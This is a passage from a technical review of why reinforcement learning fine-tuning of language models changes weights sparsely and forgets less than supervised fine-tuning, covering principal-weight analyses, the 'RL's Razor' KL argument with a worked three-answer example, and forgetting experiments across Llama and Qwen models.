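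The second part has a more serious gap. Its theorems apply to any small change to a matrix, including a random one. They bound how far an update can rotate the principal directions, but they don't show that RL updates rotate them less than other updates of the same size, so only experiments can support that claim.

### Agreement between runs

Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that different groups had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using mathematics, code or mixed data. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weight positions that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard overlap, averaged between 0.55 and 0.60 in the network's 13th block, depending on the type of weight matrix. Chance alone would give 0.37 to 0.47.

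For the matrices that compute attention queries, the overlap was 0.58, compared with a chance level of 0.43. That chance level corresponds to two runs that each change about 60% of the weights. At an overlap of 0.58, about 73% of the positions changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with about 60% by chance. The agreement is moderately above chance, and some of it probably occurs because rounding lets small weights change first.

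The changed positions also form stripes, mostly along rows in some attention matrices and along columns in others. In one run, the stripes were present at both step 240 and step 1,200, and similar stripes appear in Llama and Mistral models. Rows with smaller weights than neighboring rows could produce stripes, but scattered small weights wouldn't.

Two runs can change the same weights but move them in unrelated directions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that RL updates for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, while SFT updates for different tasks were much more alike. *Sparsity Curse* likewise found no shared directions among RL models. The pretrained weights may therefore influence which positions change without determining the direction of the change.

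### Rotation and drift in RL and SFT

Zhu and colleagues then compared rotation and spectral drift in three model families. RL barely changed the starting model's singular values and turned its principal directions very little, while SFT changed both much more. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, replicated the result on Qwen3-8B. They also added on-policy distillation to the comparison. This method trains a model on its own answers but has it match a stronger model's next-token probabilities.

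| | SFT | On-policy distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained model | SFT model | SFT model |
| Highest learning rate | 1×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁶ | 1×10⁻⁶ |
| Training steps | About 5,000 | About 300 | About 1,000 |
| Rotation in a typical layer | Up to more than 10° | About 1° | Below 0.5° |
| Spectral drift | About 0.001 | About 0.0001 | About 0.00001 |

The SFT run differed from the other two in its starting model, learning rate and length, and any of these might explain its larger rotation. On-policy distillation and RL are easier to compare because they shared a starting model, a learning rate and a set of mathematics prompts, although their batch sizes differed. The model still rotated more under distillation, so sampling from the current model doesn't alone determine the amount of rotation.

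Only one of the comparisons by Zhu and colleagues matched SFT and RL on task performance. It used two models that another group had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and the other with RL, to similar accuracy in mathematics. None of the comparisons matched the learning rate.

The main problem for all of them is the size of the update. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports that in the Olmo-3 7B models, SFT moved the weights by 15% to 16% of their total norm, and RL by only 0.06% to 0.15%. An update more than 100 times as large can rotate a matrix much further even if it has no preference for principal directions. Showing that the pretrained weights steer updates would require comparing rotation at equal update size, or against random updates of the same size.

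In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models with LoRA at four learning rates, using the same rates, prompts and batch size for SFT and GRPO. They studied the singular directions of the update itself, which turned faster during GRPO than during SFT at low rates. The gap narrowed as the rate rose. GRPO also concentrated the update in fewer directions at every rate, whereas SFT spread it out at the middle rates.

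Liu and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time to find the cause. Training on the model's own correct answers gave results like those of SFT. When they also subtracted the group's average reward, the results were like those of GRPO, even with answers collected beforehand. This is good evidence that RL and SFT updates can differ in shape at the same learning rate, and that on-policy sampling isn't the reason. But it doesn't show whether either update avoids the principal directions of the pretrained matrix, which is what the theory is about.

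*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) gives on-policy sampling a larger role in where updates fall. It found that 0.998 of the update from ordinary GRPO was perpendicular to the SFT update, compared with 0.67 when GRPO used a fixed set of answers. But a value near 1 is weak evidence of steering, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

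It is also unclear how much spectral drift matters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) put the original singular values back into 108 fine-tuned models while keeping the new directions, and accuracy on the training task never changed by more than 1.3 percentage points. Rotation may matter more. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) constrained SFT to rotate the principal directions less, and the model's internal representations stayed closer to the starting model's. The result also shows that SFT doesn't have to produce large rotations.

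### Overlap with principal weights

The theory's most specific prediction is that RL avoids principal weights. Zhu and colleagues identified the weights whose stored values had changed and checked what share were principal. That share was below chance in layer after layer, while small weights changed more often than chance would predict.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern. Of the weights that RL changed, 73% were among the smallest 30% of all weights, compared with 54% for on-policy distillation and 32% for SFT. Since RL changed about 28% of all weights, it must have changed roughly two-thirds of the small ones and a tenth of the rest.

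Rounding would produce this pattern even without steering, because principal weights tend to be large and large weights need bigger updates before their stored values change. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap fell further when they left out principal weights that were also small, which rounding would also explain. A better test would compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, or count changes in float32.

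Shiromani showed that rounding can also distort where SFT updates appear to fall. When the weights were held only in bf16 and the learning rate was 5×10⁻⁷, SFT left 99% of them unchanged. The weights that did change had unusually high curvature, but this pattern was absent when the software kept a float32 copy of the weights. The runs by Zhu and colleagues accumulated updates in float32, so rounding would have affected them less.

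Individual RL steps don't always avoid the principal directions. *GCPO* (2026) measured each step separately and found occasional spikes of overlap with them, often shortly before accuracy on held-out problems fell. Deliberately increasing the overlap lowered accuracy, and larger increases lowered it more, which suggests that principal directions matter for stable training.

### Rotating a layer without changing what it computes

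Zhu and colleagues also tried to test the cause directly. An attention layer applies a value matrix and later an output matrix. Rotating the results of the first and building the reverse rotation into the second changes the stored weights but leaves the network's function exactly the same. They did this in layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base, and in layer 20 they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. After RL, the positions of the changed weights in these two layers matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance. In the untouched layers, the agreement remained high.

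The experiment shows that which positions change depends on the stored weights, not on the architecture alone. But it doesn't show that principal directions or curvature are responsible. Rotating a matrix in this way preserves its singular values and rotates its singular directions with it, so the structure in the theory's second part is still there in new coordinates. However, the rotation changes the sizes of individual weights. If RL visibly changed small weights only because of rounding, the agreement would also disappear, since the small weights would now be in other positions. Reordering the heads has a similar problem, because a position-by-position comparison would miss a pattern that moved with its head.

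In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied how unevenly classes were represented in the pretraining data of small image classifiers, then trained the classifiers with GRPO. The more uneven the pretraining data, the fewer weights changed during RL. This is evidence that pretraining affects how many weights change, but not that it affects which ones.

### Training only some of the weights

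If RL works mainly through non-principal weights, freezing the principal ones should do little harm. Zhu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaging accuracy over four mathematics tests:

| Trainable weights | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
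| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Principal weights did worst, but the gap between the two halves was only about 1.5 points, and rounding could again contribute to it. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training randomly chosen subnetworks can match full RL training, although the very small ones that Zhang and colleagues tried did not. Good results from training one set of weights therefore don't show that ordinary RL tends to update those weights more than others.

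Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts its trainable matrices along the principal directions of the pretrained weights. In RL, it did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. The theory would predict better results from MiLoRA, which starts along the directions with the smallest singular values. But *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) found that MiLoRA also failed. It suggested that MiLoRA's starting values are so close to zero that the gradient quickly pulls the updates back toward the principal directions.

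*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) checked this explanation and found that MiLoRA's starting matrices had an average norm of 5.11. Ordinary LoRA starts at zero and trains stably, so a small starting value can't be the whole problem. MiLoRA and PiSSA start at opposite ends of the spectrum and both fail, so PiSSA's collapse is weak evidence that principal directions cause the failure.

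### Measuring curvature directly

Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in for high curvature, because measuring curvature in a large model with long answers would have taken too much compute. They relied on earlier work in which disturbing these weights sharply reduced reasoning ability. Later measurements of the Fisher information, the kind of curvature used in their weight bound, suggest that principal weights do not have high curvature.

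Before RL training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Zhang and colleagues ranked the weights by Fisher information and by the size of their gradients. The top 1% by Fisher information contained 47% of the top 1% by gradient, compared with 1% expected by chance. The largest RL gradients were therefore disproportionately on the weights to which the model's answers were most sensitive.

Shiromani measured the curvature along whole updates and divided it by the curvature along random directions of the same size. A ratio of 1 means that the update has no more effect than a random change. The RL updates in released models had ratios between 388 and 1,508, while SFT updates had ratios between 5.4 and 5.7. By this measure, RL did not take a low-curvature route, because each unit of weight movement changed the outputs far more than a unit of random movement would have.

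Part of the gap between RL and SFT comes from distance, because an SFT run's score falls as the weights move further. At equal distances, the released RL updates scored 1.2 to 4.5 times as high as SFT updates in a separate 7-billion-weight model. In runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B with float32 copies of the weights, GRPO scored about 256 after moving the weights by 0.13% of their norm, and SFT scored 35 to 59 at about the same distance. GRPO trained on mathematics and SFT on general chat, so the data may account for some of this difference.

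RL could still avoid principal weights while moving in directions of high curvature, because the principal directions of a matrix depend only on its weights, but the sensitivity of the outputs also depends on the inputs that reach the matrix and on the rest of the network. Shiromani found that most of the curvature in RL updates came from how the signs of many changes combined, and only a little from larger changes to individually sensitive weights. A map of changed positions leaves out the signs, so it doesn't show most of this effect.

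## The view that on-policy sampling selects solutions near the starting model

Two models can have nearly the same weights and still give different answers, so the size and location of weight changes don't show whether RL keeps a model's behavior close to π0. Shenfeld and colleagues (ICLR 2026) look at the outputs instead. Most tasks have many solutions. A model can solve an equation by factoring or by trial and error, in two lines or in twenty, and earn the same reward. Some solutions are much closer than others to what the starting model would have written. They argue that RL tends to end at a close one, a tendency they call "RL's Razor", because it only reweights answers that the model already gives, whereas SFT moves toward the solutions in its labels, whether or not they are close.

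The argument combines theory and experiments. The theory holds exactly for an idealized procedure that differs from ordinary RL in one important way.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The starting model gives A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. A is wrong, and B and C are correct. If we sample from the model and discard every A, 80% of the remaining answers are B and 20% are C.

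This is rejection sampling, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove a lemma about it for any finite set of answers and any reward of 0 or 1. Among all distributions that give only correct answers, the filtered one has the smallest tuned-to-base KL. The proof is short. Let p be the starting distribution, S the set of correct answers, p(S) their total probability, and p_S the filtered distribution. For any q that gives only correct answers,

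KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) − ln p(S)

The last term is the same for every such q, and the first is zero only when q equals p_S.

In the example, −ln p(S) is ln 2, or 0.69. This is the smallest KL divergence from the starting model that a perfectly accurate model can have on this prompt, and it depends only on how often the starting model was right. For a prompt that the starting model solves once in a thousand attempts, the minimum is 6.9. Any divergence above the minimum comes from changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers.

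SFT on labels that are all C produces a model that always gives C, with a KL of ln 10, or 2.30. Dropping A accounts for 0.69 of this, and dropping B for the other 1.61. If the starting model had given C only once in a million times, the KL would be 13.8, and it grows without limit as C becomes rarer. But SFT on labels that were 80% B and 20% C would reach the minimum KL exactly. The objection therefore applies to the labels SFT usually uses, which somebody else wrote without regard to how often the model gives each answer.

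Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, isolate the effect of such labels in a small classifier. Several of its outputs mean the same thing, and a teacher who is always right prefers some wordings over others. Given the same weights and prompt, SFT and RL push the model's choice of meaning in the same direction, but RL's push is smaller because it is scaled by the probability the model already gives the correct meaning. SFT also pushes the model toward the teacher's favorite wording, and under certain conditions this extra drift causes errors on an older task even though every label is correct. RL with exact gradients never creates a preference among wordings if the model starts without one.

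### From one filter to a whole training run

RL doesn't filter once and stop. To connect the lemma to training, Shenfeld and colleagues divide each round of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, into two steps:

1. Filter the current model's answers, which gives a target distribution q.
2. Move the model toward q by lowering the SFT loss on answers drawn from q.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the policy gradient is the gradient in the second step multiplied by the model's current accuracy, so the two point in the same direction. The next round filters the updated model's answers.

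The convergence theorem states that repeating these rounds leads to

π† = the π that minimizes KL(π‖π0) among all always-correct models in Π

where Π is the set of distributions that the model can represent. Besides a finite set of answers and a 0-or-1 reward, the proof needs three assumptions. Π has to be an exponential family, which roughly means a softmax whose scores are linear in the parameters. Some always-correct solution has to lie within Π. And the second step has to be exact, so that each round brings the model all the way to the best available match for q. Inexact steps are allowed only if the shortfalls, summed over the whole run, stay finite.

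The paper acknowledges that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family, so a real run may miss the exact minimum. The second assumption also holds only approximately, because a softmax never gives a wrong answer a probability of exactly zero, so a model can approach perfect accuracy but never reach it.

Exact steps are the furthest from how RL is done in practice. If the model can represent any distribution over A, B and C, an exact second step takes it to 80% B and 20% C in the first round, and later rounds change nothing. This procedure is SFT on the model's own correct answers, run to convergence. In practice, RL moves the model one small step toward the filtered distribution and then draws new samples from the updated model, which shifts the target.

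### The same example under ordinary policy gradient

The three-answer example is small enough to check what happens with small steps. Give each answer its own logit z, the score that the softmax turns into a probability, and let J be the accuracy, π_B + π_C. Gradient ascent on J changes each logit in proportion to

∂J/∂z_i = π_i · (r_i − J)

where r_i is the reward. At the start this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for B and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for C. The gap between their logits therefore grows at the rate

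(1 − J) · (π_B − π_C) = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Keeping the original ratio of four to one would require the logits of B and C to rise equally. B's logit rises faster, and the larger its lead, the larger its share of the next update. For accuracy to approach 100%, B's lead over A has to grow without limit. B's lead over C always grows at least 0.15 times as fast, so it also grows without limit, and the probability of B approaches 100%.

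Solving the equations for very small steps gives the whole path:

| Accuracy | C's share of the correct answers | Tuned-to-base KL | Smallest possible KL at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 3% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Limit of 100% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.69 |

So ordinary policy gradient does not reach the minimum given by the theorem. It still ends much closer to the starting model than SFT on labels that are all C, at a distance of 0.92 compared with 2.30. A run that stops at 90% accuracy stays very close to the ideal. In the limit, RL ends at the same point as SFT on labels that are all B, the correct answer with the highest probability under the starting model.

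The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it violates one of the theorem's assumptions. When steps are small, the shortfall in each round is about −ln J, which is close to the remaining error rate late in training. That rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so the sum of the shortfalls grows without bound.

GRPO behaves the same way. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derive that the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. They also trained a softmax model with three correct outputs, and its probability became concentrated on the one it had favored at the start. When the three outputs started with equal probability, chance differences in sampling led GRPO to concentrate on an arbitrary one. The symmetry that Liang and colleagues prove for exact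 gradients is therefore easily broken when a model learns from samples.

Once an answer becomes rare, it has little chance of recovering. An answer with a probability of 0.001, for example, has only about a 6% chance of appearing in a group of 64 samples. In a language model, however, different answers share weights, so training on one solution can also raise the probability of a similar one. Still, the collapse is consistent with a common observation that Lochab and colleagues set out to explain. RL often raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

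### What would preserve the mix of correct answers

On-policy sampling alone doesn't determine where a run ends. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that natural policy gradient, in the limit of very small steps, does converge to the optimal solution with the smallest tuned-to-base KL. Natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities, where ordinary gradient ascent measures it by how much it changes the parameters. For a single prompt, each probability then changes at the rate

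π_i · (r_i − J)

Since B and C earn the same reward, both grow by the same percentage and their ratio stays at four to one. The same rewards and on-policy distribution therefore give a KL of 0.69 under one update rule and 0.92 under the other. Ordinary runs use Adam, not natural gradient, so the theorem is at best a rough guide to them.

A KL penalty would also preserve the ratio, by a standard result derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026).

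 Under a penalty of strength β, the best model is

π(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Equally rewarded answers have the same exponential factor. With β = 0.2, the probabilities in the example are 0.7% for A, 79.5% for B and 19.9% for C.

That formula describes the optimum, and training can take a poor route toward it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and constructs a case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet training drives that answer's probability to nearly zero while the average reward keeps rising. This happens even with exact gradients. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to permit a high final reward is too weak to protect the best answer during training.

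The construction works only with rewards that give partial credit. With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct answer is a best answer, so when the average reward rises, the total probability of the best answers rises too. But many RL rewards give partial credit, and then reweighting the model's own answers doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the good ones.

Huang and colleagues recommend a stronger penalty with a reference model that is repeatedly reset to the current model. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the result stays tied to π0 despite the resets. Each round then multiplies the odds of every correct answer against every wrong one by the same factor, so in the three-answer example the ratio of B to C stays the same however many resets there are.

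### The trade-off curves

Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL and SFT on three language tasks and one robot task. None of the RL runs used a KL penalty, so a penalty can't account for the results.

In the language experiments, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Six standard tests of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding measured how much of its earlier ability it lost. The mathematics dataset had final answers but no worked solutions, so the SFT labels came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model. R1 attempted each problem up to 16 times, and the training set included one correct solution for each of the 96% of problems it solved. GPT-4o supplied the chemistry answers in the same way.

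In the robot experiment, OpenVLA 7B, a model that turns images and instructions into movements, learned to pick up a can in a simulator. The older skill was opening and closing drawers. For SFT, RT-1, another robot model, provided ten successful demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. For RL, OpenVLA made five attempts of its own from each position in every round and received a reward only when it succeeded.

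The published settings for the language experiments allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL. The researchers fitted each method's trade-off curve to the models within two points of the best trade-offs.

As accuracy on the new task rose, accuracy on the old tasks stayed nearly flat under RL but fell under SFT. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their older abilities at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task.

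RL's lead might come from the range of SFT learning rates tested, though not from giving RL more settings to choose from, since SFT had more. In the language experiments, the SFT rates never went below 1×10⁻⁵, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found in distillation experiments that a lower rate can remove most of the forgetting. This concern applies less to the robot experiment, where the SFT rates went down to 1×10⁻⁶.

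The size of the gap also depends on which model wrote the solutions used for SFT. DeepSeek R1's solutions are probably very unlike what a 3-billion-weight model would write, which may be why the gap was widest in mathematics, as the theory predicts. SFT on solutions closer to the model's own style might have produced a smaller gap.

The researchers repeated the SFT runs in chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off. They did not run RL at those sizes, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the gap between the methods changes with scale.

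### Separating on-policy data from negative examples

To find out whether on-policy data or negative examples matter more, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry task:

| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers collected beforehand | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a method related to DPO. The correct answers in its training pairs were the SFT labels, and the incorrect ones came from an external model.

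1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, kept more of the model's older abilities than SimPO and SFT did, and reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. The paper concludes that on-policy data is the critical factor and negative examples are not.

The experiment measured base-to-tuned KL, whereas the theorem is about tuned-to-base KL. At any fixed accuracy, though, the model that preserves the mix of correct answers is closest to the base model by both measures, so the mismatch matters less than it might seem. Suppose three models in the earlier example all still give A 1% of the time. Base-to-tuned KL is 1.6 for the one that keeps B and C at a ratio of four to one, 1.7 for the one that policy gradient produces, and 3.2 for one that gives C 98% of the time.

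The agreement between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce is weaker evidence than it looks, because their average gradients are almost the same. In the earlier group of eight answers, the Dr. GRPO weights of 0.625 and −0.375 are the 1–0 Reinforce weights minus 0.375. Subtracting a constant from every weight doesn't change the average gradient, because weighting all of a model's own samples equally gives an average gradient of zero. Negative examples in GRPO mainly make the gradient less noisy. The two methods should therefore produce similar models whether or not other kinds of negative examples would help.

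The comparison of SFT with SimPO does test a real difference, and the negative examples didn't help there. But SimPO's wrong answers weren't the model's own mistakes, and its loss has a different form from GRPO's. One task and one model size are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

Chen and colleagues independently found that plain REINFORCE can also resist forgetting as well as GRPO does. But Self-SFT, which trains only on the starting model's correct answers, still forgot severely. This result fits poorly with the theorem, since Self-SFT is the closest practical match to its exact procedure and should end near the minimum. One possible reason is that a real run repeats a limited set of sampled answers, so the model learns those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from.

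The four-way test also doesn't show which prompts cause the extra divergence. If all 64 sampled answers to a question are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO or 1–0 Reinforce. SFT and SimPO still train it on GPT-4o's correct answer, and by the lemma, solving a question that the model almost never gets right requires a large KL. Some of the extra divergence under SFT may therefore come from hard questions that have no effect on RL training.

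Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prefer an explanation of this kind in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a model that handles images and text on seven tasks in a row and found that neither the KL penalty nor written reasoning was the main reason RL caused less forgetting. They attribute the difference to RL concentrating its updates on questions within the model's ability. Their SFT runs used a learning rate ten times higher than their RL runs, so step size could also have contributed.

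Shenfeld and colleagues use their four-way test to argue against an earlier version of that work, which they interpret as crediting negative examples. The test doesn't bear on the newer explanation, because both of its on-policy methods skip the questions the model never solves. Running SFT on GPT-4o's answers to only the questions the model sometimes solves would help distinguish the two explanations.

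## The view that on-policy data protects older abilities

Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) agree that RL forgets less because it trains on the model's own current answers, but they attribute this benefit to how each method moves probability between old skills and new ones. They also try to show where the usual intuition that RL should forget more goes wrong.

### Why RL might be expected to forget more

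SFT minimizes the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), and RL with a KL penalty of strength β minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*). The RL result follows from the formula for the best model under the penalty, which in logarithms is

log π* = log π0 + r/β − log Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the reverse KL gives

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = −β·KL(π‖π*) + β·log Z

The last term doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the RL objective on the left is the same as minimizing the reverse KL.

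Forward and reverse KL penalize different errors because, as Lambert explains, forward KL averages over the target's answers and reverse KL averages over the model's own. Suppose old skills make up 75% of the target and a new skill makes up 25%. A model that reproduces only the new part has an infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of 1.39 (−ln 0.25). By this reasoning, SFT should preserve old skills and RL might lose them.

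### Two bell curves on a line

Chen and colleagues tested the intuition on a target made of two normal distributions. The old peak, at −3, holds 75% of the probability and stands for existing knowledge. The new peak, at 3.5, holds the other 25% and stands for the new task. They measured how much of each peak the model's curve covered, and stopped training once coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9.

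The first model was a single bell curve that started near the old peak. It lost 0.64 of its coverage of the old peak with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. This order matches the intuition, though the gap is small.

The second model had two peaks, one near the old peak and a smaller one at 0.5. Forward KL stretched the smaller peak toward the new task and then drew probability away from the old peak, which lost 0.12 of its coverage. Reverse KL moved the smaller peak to the new task and left the old peak largely intact. Chen and colleagues consider the two-peaked model more realistic because language models can do many things before fine-tuning. But when they put the new task farther from the model's smaller peak, reverse KL began to shrink the old peak too.

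The reversal between the two simulations may come partly from a change of target, as well as from the change in the model's number of peaks. Reverse KL scores the model's samples by their probability under the target. Samples from the old peak score well if the target includes that peak, and training leaves them alone, but if the target has only the new peak, they score badly and training moves the model away from them. The paper's main text describes both objectives as relative to the new peak, while its appendix gives a target with both peaks, and neither description seems to fit both results. With both peaks in the target, a one-peaked model that starts on the old peak should stay there under reverse KL and never learn the new task. With only the new peak in the target, reverse KL should empty the old peak of the two-peaked model.

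A larger difference is that the simulation puts old and new skills in one distribution, so a sample can come from either. In a language model, old skills mostly belong to other prompts. A model trained on arithmetic puzzles never samples an answer to a history question during training, so neither objective directly rewards it for retaining its knowledge of history. That knowledge changes only because both tasks use the same weights. The two-peaked model shares almost no parameters between skills, since each peak has its own position and width. So the simulation shows that reverse KL needn't cause forgetting, but not that it is why RL forgets less.

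Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model's average score on eight general tests fell from 66.8 to 55.8. When they added a penalty for diverging from the starting model on the translation prompts, the final score was still only 57.8.

### Gains and losses in Llama and Qwen

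The main experiments used two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each run trained a model on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown puzzle. Chen and colleagues then tested it on the other two, on competition mathematics and on two safety tests. They generated the SFT answers with Llama 3.3 70B and kept only the correct ones.

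For the larger models, the first number in each cell below is the gain on the trained task, and the second is the average loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Starting model | Trained on | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
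| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT gained more than GRPO in three of the six cases, so part of its forgetting there could be a result of learning more. That can't explain its forgetting in the other three. For example, Llama trained on MMLU gained more from GRPO than from SFT, yet it lost 38.5 points elsewhere after SFT and none after GRPO.

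Some of the SFT losses look more like a change in how the model responds than a loss of knowledge. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, Llama 3.1 8B started with a 41.6% win rate against GPT-4. After training on Countdown, a number puzzle, the rate was 0.0% with SFT and 42.0% with RL. A model that had lost only some of its knowledge would still win occasionally, so a rate of zero fits better with a model that answers every request as if it were a number puzzle.

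Chen and colleagues also varied the learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers. A rate of 1×10⁻⁵ caused less forgetting than 1×10⁻⁴ but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. They tested only two rates, so a better-tuned SFT baseline might close more of the gap. In distillation experiments that held the objective and learning rate fixed, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found that on-policy answers didn't consistently reduce forgetting.

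### Removing the KL penalty and the advantage

GRPO differs from SFT in its data, its KL penalty and its use of advantages. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in every case except Llama models trained on IFEval. This result supports their claim that on-policy data protects older abilities. It also weakens the link between their experiments and their simulation, because RL without the penalty no longer minimizes a reverse KL to the reweighted starting model.

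The penalty may still matter in long runs. When Lai and colleagues removed it, average accuracy over their seven tasks hardly changed (59.5% without it, 60.0% with it), but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. The resulting model also did worse on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. When it reasoned before answering, its accuracy was 12.4 points below the starting model's.

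To test the effect of the advantage, Chen and colleagues replaced GRPO with REINFORCE. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE weights answers in the same way as 1–0 Reinforce. Models trained with REINFORCE on MMLU or Countdown lost almost nothing on other tasks, but they often learned much less than with GRPO, and a model that learns little would be expected to forget less. Llama gained 7.5 points on Countdown with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO. On IFEval, Llama learned about equally well with both methods, but with REINFORCE it lost 7.7 points on other tasks, more than twice as much as with GRPO. It lost 27.8 points with SFT, so the advantage might reduce forgetting somewhat, but it can't account for most of the difference between GRPO and SFT.

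### When on-policy answers go stale

For Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model. The data were therefore as on-policy as possible when training began, but the model still forgot a great deal. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the 70B model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the losses were 14.0, 11.9 and 0.5. In both models, Self-SFT on MMLU caused more forgetting than SFT on the 70B model's answers, even though it left a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

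Iterative-SFT, which samples new answers each epoch, largely prevented the forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested it with two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, and it matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on the new task with little or no loss on other tasks. Sampling once per epoch also takes much less compute than sampling at every step, so Iterative-SFT could be a practical substitute for RL.

Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT are identical in the first epoch, when both train on correct answers from the starting model. Any difference in their results must come from later epochs, when Self-SFT reuses its old answers and Iterative-SFT gets new ones. The new answers come from the current model, and the model hasn't already trained on them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of staleness from that of repetition. Using a second, different set of answers from the starting model for the second epoch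 would separate them. If that also prevented forgetting, the problem would be repetition.

Repetition could do so much damage because the model keeps memorizing the answers' wording after its accuracy has stopped improving. Let J be the model's accuracy on a prompt. If SFT always used fresh correct answers from the current model, its average gradient would be that of log J, which shrinks toward zero as J approaches 1. At 90% accuracy, log J can rise by only another 0.11. With a fixed set of answers, the loss keeps falling until the model reproduces those answers. Suppose the set holds five different correct answers of 100 tokens each, and the model typically gives each token a probability of 0.8. The log-probability of each answer is then about −22. A model that gave only these five answers, equally often, would raise it to −1.6. After accuracy has stopped improving, the loss can therefore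 fall by about another 20 purely through memorization.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes staleness in terms of the partial answers a model produces. A fixed dataset keeps training the model to continue partial answers it might no longer produce. The paper attributes forgetting to this mismatch combined with aggressive training, not to the SFT loss alone. In its experiments, a mild SFT run taught the new task efficiently.

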